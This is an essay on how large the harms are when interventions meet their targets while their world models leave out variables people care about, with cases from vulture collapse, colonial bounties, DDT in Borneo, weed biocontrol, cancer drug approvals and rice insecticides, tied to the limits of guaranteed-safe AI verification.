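# Optimizers that met their targets and harmed what their models left out: how to judge the size of the harm

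## The question and the terms needed to answer it

In about 1994, Indian farmers began giving sick cattle diclofenac, a common painkiller. The drug worked and did the cattle no harm. But vultures that fed on the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure, and within a few years India had lost more than 95 percent of its vultures. Carcasses then rotted in the open. In *The Social Costs of Keystone Species Collapse*, Frank and Sudarshan (2024) estimate that human death rates rose by more than 4 percent in districts where vultures had been common.

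Critics tell similar stories about insecticide campaigns, irrigation quotas, fishing targets, social media feeds, software that recommends rents, and programs that hedge share portfolios. In each story, an intervention worked as designed but caused damage through something its designers had not accounted for. The stories show that such damage can happen, but not how large it tends to be. When an optimizer meets its target, how large are its effects on what the target and the model behind it leave out?

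### Four terms

An optimizer is any process that pushes a stated measure in a chosen direction. It can be software, an agency working to a quota, or a rule for treating patients or animals, even if nobody involved calculates an optimum. Its target is the measure its designers set it to improve. Its world model is the description of cause and effect that people used to choose or approve its actions, which can be anything from a system of equations to a vet's working knowledge. An omitted variable is something people care about that the optimizer's actions affect but that is in neither the target nor the world model.

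With diclofenac, the optimizer was a rule for treating livestock. The target was relief from inflammation, fever and pain, which *Removing the Threat of Diclofenac to Critically Endangered Asian Vultures* (2006) lists as the drug's livestock uses. The world model covered only the dose's effect on the cow, so it omitted the vultures and their effect on the health of people living nearby.

### Guaranteed-safe AI and its world model

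The size of omitted effects matters most directly to guaranteed-safe AI, a line of research that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. They want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, such as a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. Three components produce this guarantee: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions change the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the system against the specification and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

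In the formal version, the AI system is a policy π, which turns past observations and actions into a probability distribution over the next action. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the modellers may not know the odds. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m). The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range. The real world does not appear in ψ(π, m), so how far the result applies to it depends on how well m represents it.

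Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require m to represent all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to over-approximate them conservatively. An over-approximation allows more behaviours than can really occur, so that a proof covering the model also covers reality. The detail needed depends on the specification and on where the system will operate, so they do not ask for a complete model of the world.

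A valid proof that a program meets its specification doesn't rule out harm to things its model omits. Suppose a program doses cattle with a painkiller. Pain runs from 0 to 7, each unit of the drug lowers it by 2, and more than 3 units would injure the cow. The specification requires that pain end at 1 or below and that the dose never exceed 3 units. The program always gives 3 units, so in the worst case pain ends at 7 − 2 × 3 = 1, which satisfies the specification. Suppose also that each unit of the dose, given across the district, kills 20 percent of the local vultures, a fact the model omits. The program then kills 60 percent of them, although the proof is still valid.

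Whether this model meets the framework's requirement depends on the specification. If the specification covers only cattle, the model is adequate by definition because vultures are irrelevant, and the certificate permits the harm. If the specification also limits human deaths, the model is inadequate because it leaves out vultures, which affect those deaths. The verifier cannot detect this inadequacy because it works from the model it is given.

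Over-approximation helps only with variables that someone has already listed. A modeller who had thought of vultures but did not know how the drug affected them could let the vulture population take any value after treatment. Verification would then rightly fail for any certificate that depended on the vultures' survival. Doing the same for every species that might touch a carcass would block almost any drug. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) argues that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to define all the variables that need modelling, and that over-approximating the known ones is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless.

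Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, separates uncertainty about the values of parameters, uncertainty about how known variables evolve, and uncertainty about which variables exist at all. Engineers have good methods for estimating parameters and much weaker ones for the other two. Seshia proposes deriving the assumptions under which a system is safe and having the system monitor them as it runs. In his driving example, a car at 20 metres per second is safe as long as, among other things, the nearest car in the next lane drifts sideways at less than 1 metre per second. The car can check this with its sensors and switch to a safer mode if the assumption fails. But the guarantee covers only objects that the sensors detect. The vultures had no equivalent monitoring, since Frank and Sudarshan knew of no tabulation of their numbers across India from before the collapse.

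Critics of the framework raise the same point. In a talk titled *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the framework moves the problem without solving it, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that sufficiently accurate models, and data about initial conditions, are very hard to obtain. A defender of verification replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that physicists have a complete formal account of the fundamental laws, and that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. The reply about physics seems weak for cases like diclofenac, because whether the drug is toxic to a vulture depends on facts about the vulture's kidneys that physics alone does not supply. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that a molecule's toxicity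 to humans depends in the same way on facts about human cells.

Their better reply is that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, we can have confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ in a proof over n steps. With ε at one in a thousand and n at 1,000, that comes to about 37 percent. However, someone has to supply ε, and the formula gives the chance of an error but not how much harm the error would do.

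Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, measured both quantities in a setting small enough to allow it. Language models wrote the rules of a board game as code, and a planning program used the code to choose moves. The code had to predict every move correctly in a sample of random games before the planner could use it. One version lacked a tie-break rule that decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. It could pass the check with 100 percent accuracy, yet an agent equivalent to it scored 40.4 percent against an opponent with the full rules, where a fair match gave 49.5. Aguilar Martín's formula for the expected harm is

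danger = cost of the omission × (1 − r)ᴺ,

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the missing rule and N is the number of games in the check. At r = 0.025, a check of 20 games misses the rule about 60 percent of the time, and a check of 200 games less than 1 percent of the time. The check was a sampling test and much weaker than a proof, but the division into a cost and a chance of missing it carries over. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

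In a board game, a researcher can measure the harm from an omission by playing 4,800 games. For a power grid or a drug supply chain, the nearest substitute is the record of past interventions that met their targets. If the harm from what their models omitted was usually a few percent of the gain, an incomplete world model would be a tolerable flaw, and better proofs would deserve most of the effort. If the harm often exceeded the gain, a certificate would be of little use until someone had audited the model for missing variables.

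The answer matters to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs the approach with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Under its current thesis, from May 2026, the programme starts with cybersecurity and aims to move later to energy, transport and medical devices. Its director, Ammann, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that as proof search and verification scale up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions. Those assumptions are probably easier to list for software with a well-defined interface than for a national power grid.

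### Which stories count

A story has to pass four tests before it can serve as evidence about the size of omitted effects.

1. An explicit target existed. Without one, a later critic can supply a target that suits the story.
2. The intervention met the target.
3. The harm ran through a variable outside both the target and the world model. Approval files, planning documents and test protocols from the time are the best guide to what the model contained.
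4. Evidence ties the harm to the intervention, through a demonstrated mechanism, a comparison with places the intervention barely touched, or preferably both.

These tests exclude two kinds of failure that often get mixed in. The first is a missed target. India banned veterinary diclofenac in 2006 to get the drug out of livestock, but farmers kept using it, partly by diverting doses meant for people, and the vultures never recovered. Because the policy fell short of its target, we can't learn from it about the side effects of success. The second is a gamed measure, where the recorded number improves but the thing it stands for does not, as in the often-told story of a colonial bounty on cobras that led residents to breed them.

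Cases that pass still differ in how avoidable the omission was, and they fall into three grades. In the first, nobody foresaw the harm, as with diclofenac. Researchers connected the drug to the dying vultures only in 2004, and Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, describe the route through carcasses as previously unrecognized. In the second, outsiders warned of the harm while the intervention went on, as with DDT. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* described the pesticide's effects on wildlife in 1962, and the US Environmental Protection Agency cancelled most of its agricultural uses in 1972. In the third, the decision-makers knew of the harm but discounted it and left it out of the model they acted on.

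Tributyltin, a very effective paint additive for keeping ships' hulls clean, shows how a case can move between grades. It came into wide use in the 1960s, when nobody expected it to make female sea snails grow male genitalia and become sterile. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci date the first restrictions to 1982, in France, more than a decade after the first reports of harm, and the worldwide ban to 2003–2008. Leaving out this harm was a first-grade omission in 1965 but looks much more like a third-grade one by 1990, so a grade has to be given for a particular date. The grades also cover only omissions. A regulator who counts a harm, gives it real weight and goes ahead anyway has made a trade-off instead.

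The grades matter for AI because they call for different remedies. Wider consultation could have added DDT's effects on birds to a world model years earlier. It could hardly have done the same for diclofenac, where only caution about scale or close monitoring of wildlife had much chance of helping. Where decision-makers already know of a harm but give it no weight, a better world model changes little unless the specification changes too.

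### The harm ratio

Comparing a drug with a fishing quota requires a common scale. The harm ratio is

R = H / G,

where G is the gain on the target and H is the total harm through omitted variables, both in one unit and both relative to the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the intervention. Benefits through omitted variables count as negative harm. A ratio above 1 means a net loss, and a ratio below 0 means that the omitted effects were beneficial on balance. The net benefit is G × (1 − R).

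A hypothetical spraying campaign raises the value of a harvest by $100 million. It kills fish worth $30 million and causes illness worth $50 million, but it also suppresses mosquitoes, which saves $10 million. Then H = 30 + 50 − 10 = 70, so R = 0.7 and the campaign has a net benefit of $30 million. If the cost of the illness could plausibly be anywhere from $20 million to $110 million, R ranges from 0.4 to 1.3, and nobody can say whether the campaign did more good than harm. Real estimates often have ranges at least that wide.

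The choice of counterfactual can matter as much as the measurements. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition on which an event causes harm if its outcome is worse than some default and an available alternative would have led to a better outcome. Ammann gives the example of a specification that bounds the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. The harm ratio also uses doing nothing as its baseline, but this makes any intervention that had a good substitute look better than it should. Meloxicam, a drug of the same type as diclofenac, does not poison vultures. Compared with treating the herd with meloxicam, diclofenac's gain is only its advantage over meloxicam, but the harm to vultures is the same.

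The first step in judging the size of the harm is to choose cases carefully, because a collection of famous disasters would inflate any average. The next steps are to measure the harm in each case and calculate its ratio to the gain. These ratios can then be used to test whether harm grew as people pushed the target harder, as a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on incomplete objectives suggests. The last step is to judge the repairs, particularly whether adding the missing variable to the target reduced the harm or shifted it onto something else.

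## Choosing the cases and checking that they happened

Anyone applying the four tests to a story first has to establish that it happened. The usual way is to trace the retellings back to documents from the time, preferably written by people with no stake in the story's moral, and check which details appear there. This gives quite different results for three popular stories about animals.

### A rumour about cobras and a file about rats

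There is little evidence that the best-known case happened, according to *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024). In the story, British officials in Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, which left the city with more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert named the "cobra effect" after this story in 2001.

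*How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake-rescue group, draws on newspapers and government files from 1868 to 1894. These show that officials did pay bounties for snakes in Madras, Bombay and Bengal. From 1872, Madras paid two annas (threepence) for each venomous snake. Officials there paid for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in March 1873. The payments reported for both months match the threepenny rate, so the figures are at least consistent with each other. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and limited it to cobras. That September a London newspaper mentioned an allegation that people had bred cobras for the money. The article's writer doubted it because Madras had so much scrubland that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

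Officials later repeated the idea as if it were obvious. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but it cited no example. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about breeding. The society's secretary thought it highly improbable because he had never known cobras to breed in confinement. He suspected the rumour arose because people collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official who wanted more bounties, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes took too long to grow for breeding to pay.

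The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The group has an interest in the result, and records can go missing. But officials arguing against higher rewards had good reason to cite any real case they knew of, so their silence is some evidence that there wasn't one.

The equivalent story about rats in Hanoi is much better documented. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert (2018), in *Interview with Michael G. Vann*, that he noticed an index card in the French colonial archives marked "destruction of animals in the city". The file held more than a hundred sheets recording daily rat kills in the spring and summer of 1902, when the French feared an outbreak of plague. The largest daily count was above 20,000, and Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives 20,112 for 21 June.

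The daily sheets contained little about the policy behind the numbers, so Vann spent about six years looking for other records and memoirs. He found that the city had paid about a cent per rat and asked only for the tails, because nobody wanted thousands of carcasses at city hall. After about three months, officials noticed live rats without tails outside the city. They then discovered rat farms in the suburban villages and a trade in rats from across northern Vietnam. The daily sheets are evidence of the killing, but the evidence for the farms comes from the other sources. Vann and Clarke's *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* reproduces forty-nine primary sources, so other people can check the work.

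Neither bounty would be evidence about omitted variables, even if the Delhi story were true. In both cases people gamed the measure, and the harm came from the number of live animals, which the officials were trying to control.

### Twenty-three cats

The third story does concern an omitted variable. In the version told in the University of Arizona's *Parachuting Cats into Borneo*, the World Health Organization (WHO) sprayed DDT in Borneo in the early 1950s and malaria declined. But the DDT also killed wasps that had controlled thatch-eating caterpillars, and roofs began to collapse. Geckos ate the poisoned insects, cats ate the geckos and died, and rats multiplied. Popular versions end with the Royal Air Force (RAF) dropping 14,000 cats by parachute.

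Holford, in *The Truth About the Flying Cats and the Cartons of Stout*, questioned how anyone could have found the 14,000 cats described in retellings and asked the British Ministry of Defence for the flight record. According to the log, an RAF crew dropped 7,000 pounds of stores at Bario, in the highlands of Sarawak, on 13 March 1960. The load included vegetable seeds, four cartons of stout for a chieftain recovering from an illness, and "over 20 cats". Borneo History's *Sarawak Cat Drop* cites two newspapers from 17 March that both gave the number as 23, so the figure in the retellings is about 600 times the number reported then.

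The cause of the cats' deaths is harder to settle. Borneo History quotes a WHO field report from 1959, the year before the flight, that attributed an unusually bad year for rats partly to spraying that had accidentally killed many cats. The link between the spraying and the rats was therefore made at the time. It is less clear which insecticide killed the cats. The spraying teams used DDT, a related insecticide called BHC, or both, and someone later treated the roofs with a more toxic product. The school handout State of Maine's *Raining Cats* names dieldrin, which is probably the more likely cause because it is considerably more poisonous to mammals than DDT. The cats may also have died from licking residue off their paws and fur, which would explain their deaths without the geckos.

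In *Parachuting cats and crushed eggs*, O'Shaughnessy (2008) writes that the Borneo story influenced the decision to ban DDT spraying, but describes the poisoning of the cats as an allegation.

With the numbers corrected, the Borneo story passes the four tests, though not strongly. The spraying had an explicit target and seems to have met it, cats and rats were outside the plan, and a report from the time connects the two. But nobody appears to have measured how much rice the rats ate, so we can't calculate a harm ratio. According to the Maine handout, malaria infected nine in ten people on the island before the spraying. If the true figure was close to that, I expect the ratio was far below 1. The inflated version, which is the one people remember, gives the opposite impression.

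### Why catalogues overstate the rate

Holford recommends Gordon Conway's work on pest control in Malaysia for a documented account of the Borneo episode. It appears in *The Careless Technology*, which Farvar and Milton (1972) edited from a 1968 conference on the ecological aspects of international development. The book is one of several well-known collections of interventions that went wrong.

Academic interest in such cases goes back at least to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Merton was mainly interested in causes, such as ignorance, error, and wanting the immediate result so much that people consider nothing else. He noted that unforeseen consequences need not be undesirable. He also warned that it is hard to show that an action caused a later event, and that people may invent their purposes afterwards. The first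 and fourth tests guard against those two problems.

Later collections were less balanced. Edward Tenner's *Why Things Bite Back* (1996) gathered examples of technologies that backfired on their users. A reviewer in the *London Review of Books* described it as "full of circumstantial evidence", and a reviewer in Princeton University's *Books* (1996) suggested that good surprises are probably as numerous as bad ones but less fun to read about.

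That remark describes selection bias, which arises when cases enter a collection because of how they turned out. Suppose a government carries out 1,000 interventions and 10 do serious harm. An author writes a catalogue that includes 8 of those 10, along with 5 of the other 990 for contrast. A reader who treats the catalogue as a fair sample will conclude that 8 in 13 interventions, or 62 percent, do serious harm, when the true rate is 1 percent.

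The author has made no factual mistake. Harmful interventions had an 80 percent chance of entering the catalogue and the others had about a 0.5 percent chance, so a harmful one was about 158 times as likely to appear. Someone who knew both chances could correct for the difference, but catalogue authors almost never know how many uneventful cases they passed over.

The same selection inflates the average harm ratio. Suppose that every intervention has the same gain, that the 10 harmful ones have a ratio of 2, and that the rest have a ratio of 0.02. The average across the catalogue is

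(8 × 2 + 5 × 0.02) / 13 ≈ 1.24,

which makes the typical intervention look like a net loss. The average across all 1,000 is (10 × 2 + 990 × 0.02) / 1,000 ≈ 0.04.

Catalogues are still useful for learning how harm happens, and a well-measured case can show how the harm changed as people pursued the target harder. But DDT, diclofenac and the famous fishery collapses are well known because something went wrong, so harm ratios from such cases estimate how bad the damage is when it is serious. Estimating how often serious damage happens requires a reference population, meaning the full set of interventions of one kind, whether or not they did harm.

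### 512 agents released against weeds

Biological control of weeds nearly provides one. Since the 1860s, people have introduced foreign insects, and more recently mites and plant diseases, to attack invasive plants. Critics often cite the best-known failures, which are frightening. Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol*, tried to find out how typical those failures were.

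The researchers began with a published list of 365 species released in the 20th century and added 147 more from the literature and from experts, for a total of 512 agents up to May 2012. They then searched for reports of an agent attacking any plant other than its target, and graded each case on a five-step scale from minimal (occasional feeding) to massive (heavy damage and rapid population decline). They counted impacts graded moderate or worse as significant, because those harm the plant population as well as individual plants.

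Of the 512 agents, 469 had no recorded effect on other plants and 39 had minimal or minor effects. Only 4, or 0.8 percent, harmed a non-target plant population. The worst was the cactus moth, famous for suppressing prickly pear in Australia. After people introduced it to the Caribbean, it reached Florida, where it may drive a rare native cactus to extinction. The other three were beetles that attacked native thistles.

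One of the beetles, a seed weevil released in North America in 1969, fits the later grades of omission better than the first. Scientists tested it before the release and found it safe for crops, but rangeland managers at the time placed little value on native thistles. Suckling and Sforza consider the damage predictable and say that regulators would not permit the release today.

The 0.8 percent depends considerably on the choice of denominator. The 512 agents include some that never established and so had little chance to do good or harm. In New Zealand, about 36 percent of agents failed to establish. If that share held worldwide, the rate among established agents would be 4 in about 328, or 1.2 percent. The harm ratio also applies only to interventions that met their target, and only 24 percent of New Zealand's agents clearly helped control their weeds. If that share held worldwide, about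 123 agents would have succeeded. If all four harmful agents were among them, the rate would be about 3 percent, which is still low but about four times the original 0.8 percent.

A bigger limitation is that these numbers cover only direct attacks on plants. Diclofenac did its damage through a chain of effects, and the equivalent here would be a change that spreads through the food web after the weed disappears. Suckling and Sforza assessed such indirect effects separately but found less information and mostly weak evidence. They listed four cases of at least moderate size and regarded two of them as hypothetical. In one of those two, beetles that strip saltcedar trees may have removed nesting habitat from an endangered bird, the southwestern willow flycatcher. This concern led the US to stop people moving the beetles between states. In one of the better-supported cases, clearing St John's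 wort made way for other weeds.

Both authors also work in the field they were assessing. Sforza's affiliations include the US Department of Agriculture's European Biological Control Laboratory, and Suckling works on biosecurity at a New Zealand research institute. Their paper warns that failing to use biological control has a large opportunity cost. I don't think this undermines the count of four, which anyone can check against their published table of cases. It matters more for judgement calls, such as whether damage is minor or moderate and when evidence is too weak to include.

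### Projects and cancer drugs

Selection can also favour good news, as a dispute about development projects shows. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), the economist Albert Hirschman proposed that a "hiding hand" often helps planners. In his account, they start a project because they underestimate its difficulties, but they also underestimate their own ability to solve problems. One of his examples was a paper mill in what is now Bangladesh. When the bamboo it depended on flowered and died, the managers found new supplies. Hirschman based the idea on 11 projects.

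Flyvbjerg and Sunstein tested Hirschman's idea on 2,062 projects in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand* (2016). If he was right, projects that cost more than planned should tend to deliver extra benefits that outweigh the extra costs. They found the reverse in nearly four-fifths of the projects. They argue that Hirschman's pattern exists but is a special case, which attracts attention because it is a pleasant surprise. Lavagnon Ika objected in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance* (2018) that this kind of test attacks a straw man, because it reduces Hirschman's argument about creativity to a comparison of cost and benefit overruns.

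I think the test is fairly strong evidence against the claim that ignorance usually helps, but it provides little evidence about omitted variables. A project could enter the comparison only if someone had forecast a quantity and later recorded it, so the quantities compared were necessarily in the planners' models. A dam that produced all the electricity its planners promised would count as a success on benefits, even if it destroyed a fishery that the forecast left out. Most of the failures in the sample are missed targets, which the second test excludes.

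Drugs approved on surrogate endpoints come closer to what we need. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a trial uses in place of the outcome patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage in place of longer life. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant accelerated approval to a drug based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The company must then run further trials to confirm the benefit. The list of approvals exists before anyone knows the results of those trials, so it avoids the selection problem in catalogues.

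Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff followed up accelerated approvals for cancer drugs in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (2024). They counted 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, treating each use of a drug separately. Confirmatory trials showed longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43 percent. But the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, so at least 9 had regular approval without a demonstrated benefit of either kind. Companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved.

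An earlier study by Kim and Prasad looked at 36 cancer approvals from 2008 to 2012 that had relied on a surrogate, including some outside the accelerated programme. After a median of 4.4 years, 5 of the drugs had shown a survival benefit, 18 had failed to show one, and the effect of the other 13 was unknown.

These follow-ups show that meeting a target often leaves it unclear whether the real goal was met. They don't give a rate of harm, because a drug without a demonstrated survival benefit may still help a little, do nothing, or shorten lives. They also cover only the patients, so a similar follow-up on diclofenac would have recorded the health of the cattle and missed the harm to vultures.

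### Harms that nobody measured

Harms that nobody measures create the opposite bias, because they are missing from both catalogues and counts based on a reference population. If another 30 of the 1,000 interventions in the example did serious harm that nobody noticed, the true rate would be 4 percent, but a researcher who divided the known cases by the total would still report 1 percent. A low rate can therefore mean that harm is rare or that few people looked.

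Suckling and Sforza acknowledge that most biocontrol programmes lack studies after release. Suppose that only half of the 512 agents had received a proper follow-up, and that all four harmful agents came from that half. If the other half were harmful at the same rate, the true rate would be 4 in 256, or 1.6 percent. If only a tenth had been followed up, the same reasoning would give about 8 percent. Suckling and Sforza argue that someone would probably have noticed a serious decline in a plant population even without a formal study. That is plausible for a large cactus in Florida, but I find it less convincing for insects that depend on a thistle, or for birds that nest in a tree that beetles have stripped over several years.

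Slow and widely spread harms are the easiest to miss, especially when they fall outside the job of whoever runs the intervention. The estimate of human deaths from the loss of India's vultures appeared about three decades after farmers began using diclofenac, so neither a catalogue from 2000 nor a careful review of every veterinary drug then on sale could have included it.

Catalogues make serious harm look more common than it is, while missing measurements make it look rarer. The net effect of these two biases is unpredictable. Missing measurements can also make a famous case's harm ratio too low, because the estimate includes only the damage that someone measured.

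To find the true rate, a researcher would have to draw interventions at random from an official register and then search widely for damage from each one. This would take a lot of work. If 1 percent of interventions do serious harm, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing none of them (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The researcher would need a sample of about 300 for a 95 percent chance of including at least one, and each intervention might need the kind of work that Frank and Sudarshan did on the vultures.

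## Measuring the harm of insecticide campaigns

Researchers have studied the harm from insecticides at many scales, from small plots of rice to comparisons of more than a thousand US counties. The harm takes two main forms. Sprays can kill the predators that kept pests down, leaving farmers with more pests than before, and can injure people and wildlife that have nothing to do with the crop.

### Why pests come back after spraying

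A spray kills many of the pests in a field, along with many of the spiders, beetles or mites that eat them. The surviving predators have little food, so they starve or breed slowly. The surviving pests still have a whole crop to feed on and fewer enemies, so they recover first. Their numbers often rise above the level they would have reached without the spray, and stay high until the predators catch up. This is called pest resurgence. *Indirect Effect of Pesticides on Insects and Other Arthropods* (Sánchez-Bayo, 2021) gives an early example from California, where growers used DDT against red scale, a citrus pest. The DDT also killed the parasitic wasp that controlled the scale, and scale numbers doubled within a year.

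Janssen and van Rijn (2021), in *Pesticides do not significantly reduce arthropod pest densities*, modelled resurgence with one equation for the pests and one for their predators. The predator population holds steady when its births match its deaths:

acN / (N + D) = m + pq

Here N is the number of pests per square metre, a is the most pests one predator can eat in a day, and c is the number of new predators that result from each pest eaten. D is the pest density at which a predator eats at half its maximum rate. The predators' natural death rate is m per day. The insecticide adds a death rate of p for the pests and pq for the predators, so q measures how sensitive the predators are compared with the pests. Solving for N gives the pest density at which the field settles:

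N* = (m + pq)D / (ac − m − pq)

Janssen and van Rijn took their values from work on thrips and predatory mites: m = 0.1, D = 1,500, a = 4 and c = 0.375. Without spraying, N* = 0.1 × 1,500 / 1.4, or about 107 pests per square metre. If an insecticide adds a death rate of 0.1 per day for the pests and half that for the predators (p = 0.1, q = 0.5), N* becomes 0.15 × 1,500 / 1.35, or about 167. Pest numbers rise by more than half, even though the insecticide is twice as deadly to the pests as to the predators.

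This happens because a predator has to replace itself before it dies, and one with a shorter life needs more prey around it to do that. In the full model, the same spraying cuts the predators from about 60 per square metre to about 16. Much heavier spraying does leave fewer pests than not spraying. At p = 0.15 the predators die out and the pests settle at about 96, but the farmer then depends entirely on the insecticide.

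Most crops are harvested before pest and predator populations can stabilize, so Janssen and van Rijn also simulated a season of 100 days, or five pest generations, with a spray every 14 days. In their main example, each spray killed roughly 63 percent of the pests and 39 percent of the predators. With spraying, the average pest density up to a given day was lower for the first 33 to 39 days (1.65 to 1.95 generations) and higher after that. A trial that ended on day 20, after one generation, would therefore make the treatment look successful even though it left the farmer with more pests over the season.

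The prediction depends on how well the predators control the pest. In a more detailed model, where predators could attack the pest only during a short stage of its life, spraying raised total pest numbers only if it killed a large share of the predators.

### What field trials found

To test the prediction, Janssen and van Rijn looked for field trials that compared sprayed with unsprayed plots, counted pests on the plants, and lasted at least two pest generations. Their searches returned just over 5,000 results, and they examined 444 publications closely. Only 25, covering 33 pest species, had suitable data, partly because several experiments had ended too early.

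Researchers had seen natural enemies of the pest at the site in about 71 percent of the data sets. There, insecticides had no significant effect on pest numbers on average, and pests were more numerous with spraying about 47 percent of the time. Where nobody had recorded natural enemies, insecticides reduced pests significantly. Insecticidal seed coatings strongly reduced pests in 12 time series from three publications, even with natural enemies present, but not in the studies that reported seasonal averages.

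The trials therefore support a weaker claim than the model does. They show that spraying often achieves little over a season, but not that it usually makes things worse. The evidence on fields without natural enemies is also thin, with only 5 time series and 14 seasonal averages. For 11 of those averages, nobody had stated that natural enemies were absent. When Janssen and van Rijn reclassified these 11, the effect in the remaining 3 was no longer significant.

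The result could be biased in either direction. Most plots were small and close together, so predators could return quickly from neighbouring unsprayed plots, which would hide resurgence. But one of the four literature searches used the phrase "pest resurgence", which may have favoured trials where it happened. The analysis also counted pests rather than harvests, so it could miss the value of a spray that protected the crop at a vulnerable moment.

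In *Landscape structure influences natural pest suppression in a rice agroecosystem*, Ali, Clemente-Orta and colleagues (2023) measured how much grain predators save. They released brown planthoppers, which suck sap from rice, into unsprayed fields in Bangladesh and put mesh cages over some plots to keep predators out. Planthoppers multiplied inside the cages, and the caged plants lost 15 to 37 percent of their grain, depending on the place and year. Outside the cages, planthoppers never reached damaging numbers. A spray that kills only some of the predators would probably cause a smaller loss. The cages may also have increased the loss by trapping planthoppers that would otherwise have left.

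### Indonesia's rice and the brown planthopper

The same insect caused the best-known case of resurgence. From the 1960s, Indonesia's government promoted a package of high-yielding rice varieties, fertilizer, irrigation and insecticide. Farmers who bought seed on credit through village cooperatives had to take the whole package, and officials advised spraying on a fixed schedule, whether or not pests had appeared. Thorburn (2015) reports in *The Rise and Demise of Integrated Pest Management in Rice in Indonesia* that average yields rose from 2 to 4.5 tonnes per hectare during the 1970s and 1980s. Indonesia, previously the world's largest rice importer, was self-sufficient by 1984, so the programme had met its target.

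The planthopper had been so unimportant that the two main books on Asian rice pests from the 1960s did not include a picture of it. It is well suited to surviving insecticides because a female lays 200 to 400 eggs inside the leaf sheaths, where sprays do not reach them, and the life cycle takes only 22 days. Spraying kills the bugs and spiders that eat its eggs and young. Outbreaks began in the mid-1970s and subsided when farmers planted resistant varieties. They returned in 1985–86, when planthoppers destroyed an estimated 275,000 hectares of rice in two seasons.

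That estimate is uncertain because officials routinely reduced the damage figures as reports moved up the hierarchy. The government learned the extent of the outbreak only after farmers from President Suharto's home village appealed to his brother.

At 4.5 tonnes per hectare, 275,000 hectares would have produced about 1.2 million tonnes. Indonesia harvested roughly 10 million hectares of rice a year in the mid-1980s, so an extra 2.5 tonnes per hectare added about 25 million tonnes a year. By this rough calculation, the loss from the outbreak was about 5 percent of one year's gain.

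But much of the gain came from better seed, water and fertilizer. *Invertebrates in Rice Production Systems* (Islam, Heong and colleagues, 2012) reports that after 30 years of spraying rice, farmers still had no good evidence that it raised their yields. If the insecticide's own contribution was close to zero, its harm ratio could be very high even though the ratio for the whole programme was low. The harm ratio therefore depends on whether we treat the programme or the spraying as the optimizer.

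It is also hard to say how much of the outbreak was due to insecticide. Islam and colleagues note that in 1974 planthoppers became a pest in many of the areas that the government had sprayed from the air against another insect. In a Philippine experiment they cite, some pests became nearly four times as common in sprayed plots as in an unsprayed one. However, planthoppers survive better and lay more eggs on heavily fertilized rice, and a planthopper outbreak in Japan led to a famine in 1732, long before modern insecticides.

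The rice was also unusually uniform. Three quarters of Indonesia's high-yielding varieties descended from the same maternal parent. Breeders introduced varieties that resisted planthoppers, but new types of planthopper that could feed on them soon spread. Thorburn says the varieties that failed in 1985–86 were based on IR64, while Islam and colleagues say IR36. IR36 seems more likely, since Thorburn also describes Indonesian breeders crossing it with local rice.

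Fertilizer alone often wasn't enough to cause an outbreak. Islam and colleagues report that planthoppers often stayed scarce in heavily fertilized fields without insecticide, although some trials found fairly high numbers. This suggests that vulnerable crops were often damaged because the planthoppers' predators were gone. Uniform varieties help explain why the damage spread so far, because a planthopper that could feed on one field could feed on the next. Insecticide probably also helped the new types of planthopper, which could feed on resistant rice, to spread by leaving fewer predators to kill them.

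Because these causes reinforced each other, there is no fixed percentage of the loss to assign to insecticide. If an outbreak requires both a vulnerable rice variety and a shortage of predators, removing either would prevent it, so a counterfactual calculation attributes the whole loss to each. Researchers could measure the interaction by growing resistant and vulnerable rice with and without spraying. Indonesia's 1986 ban on many rice insecticides did not isolate the effect of insecticide, because the same decree changed which varieties and crops farmers planted.

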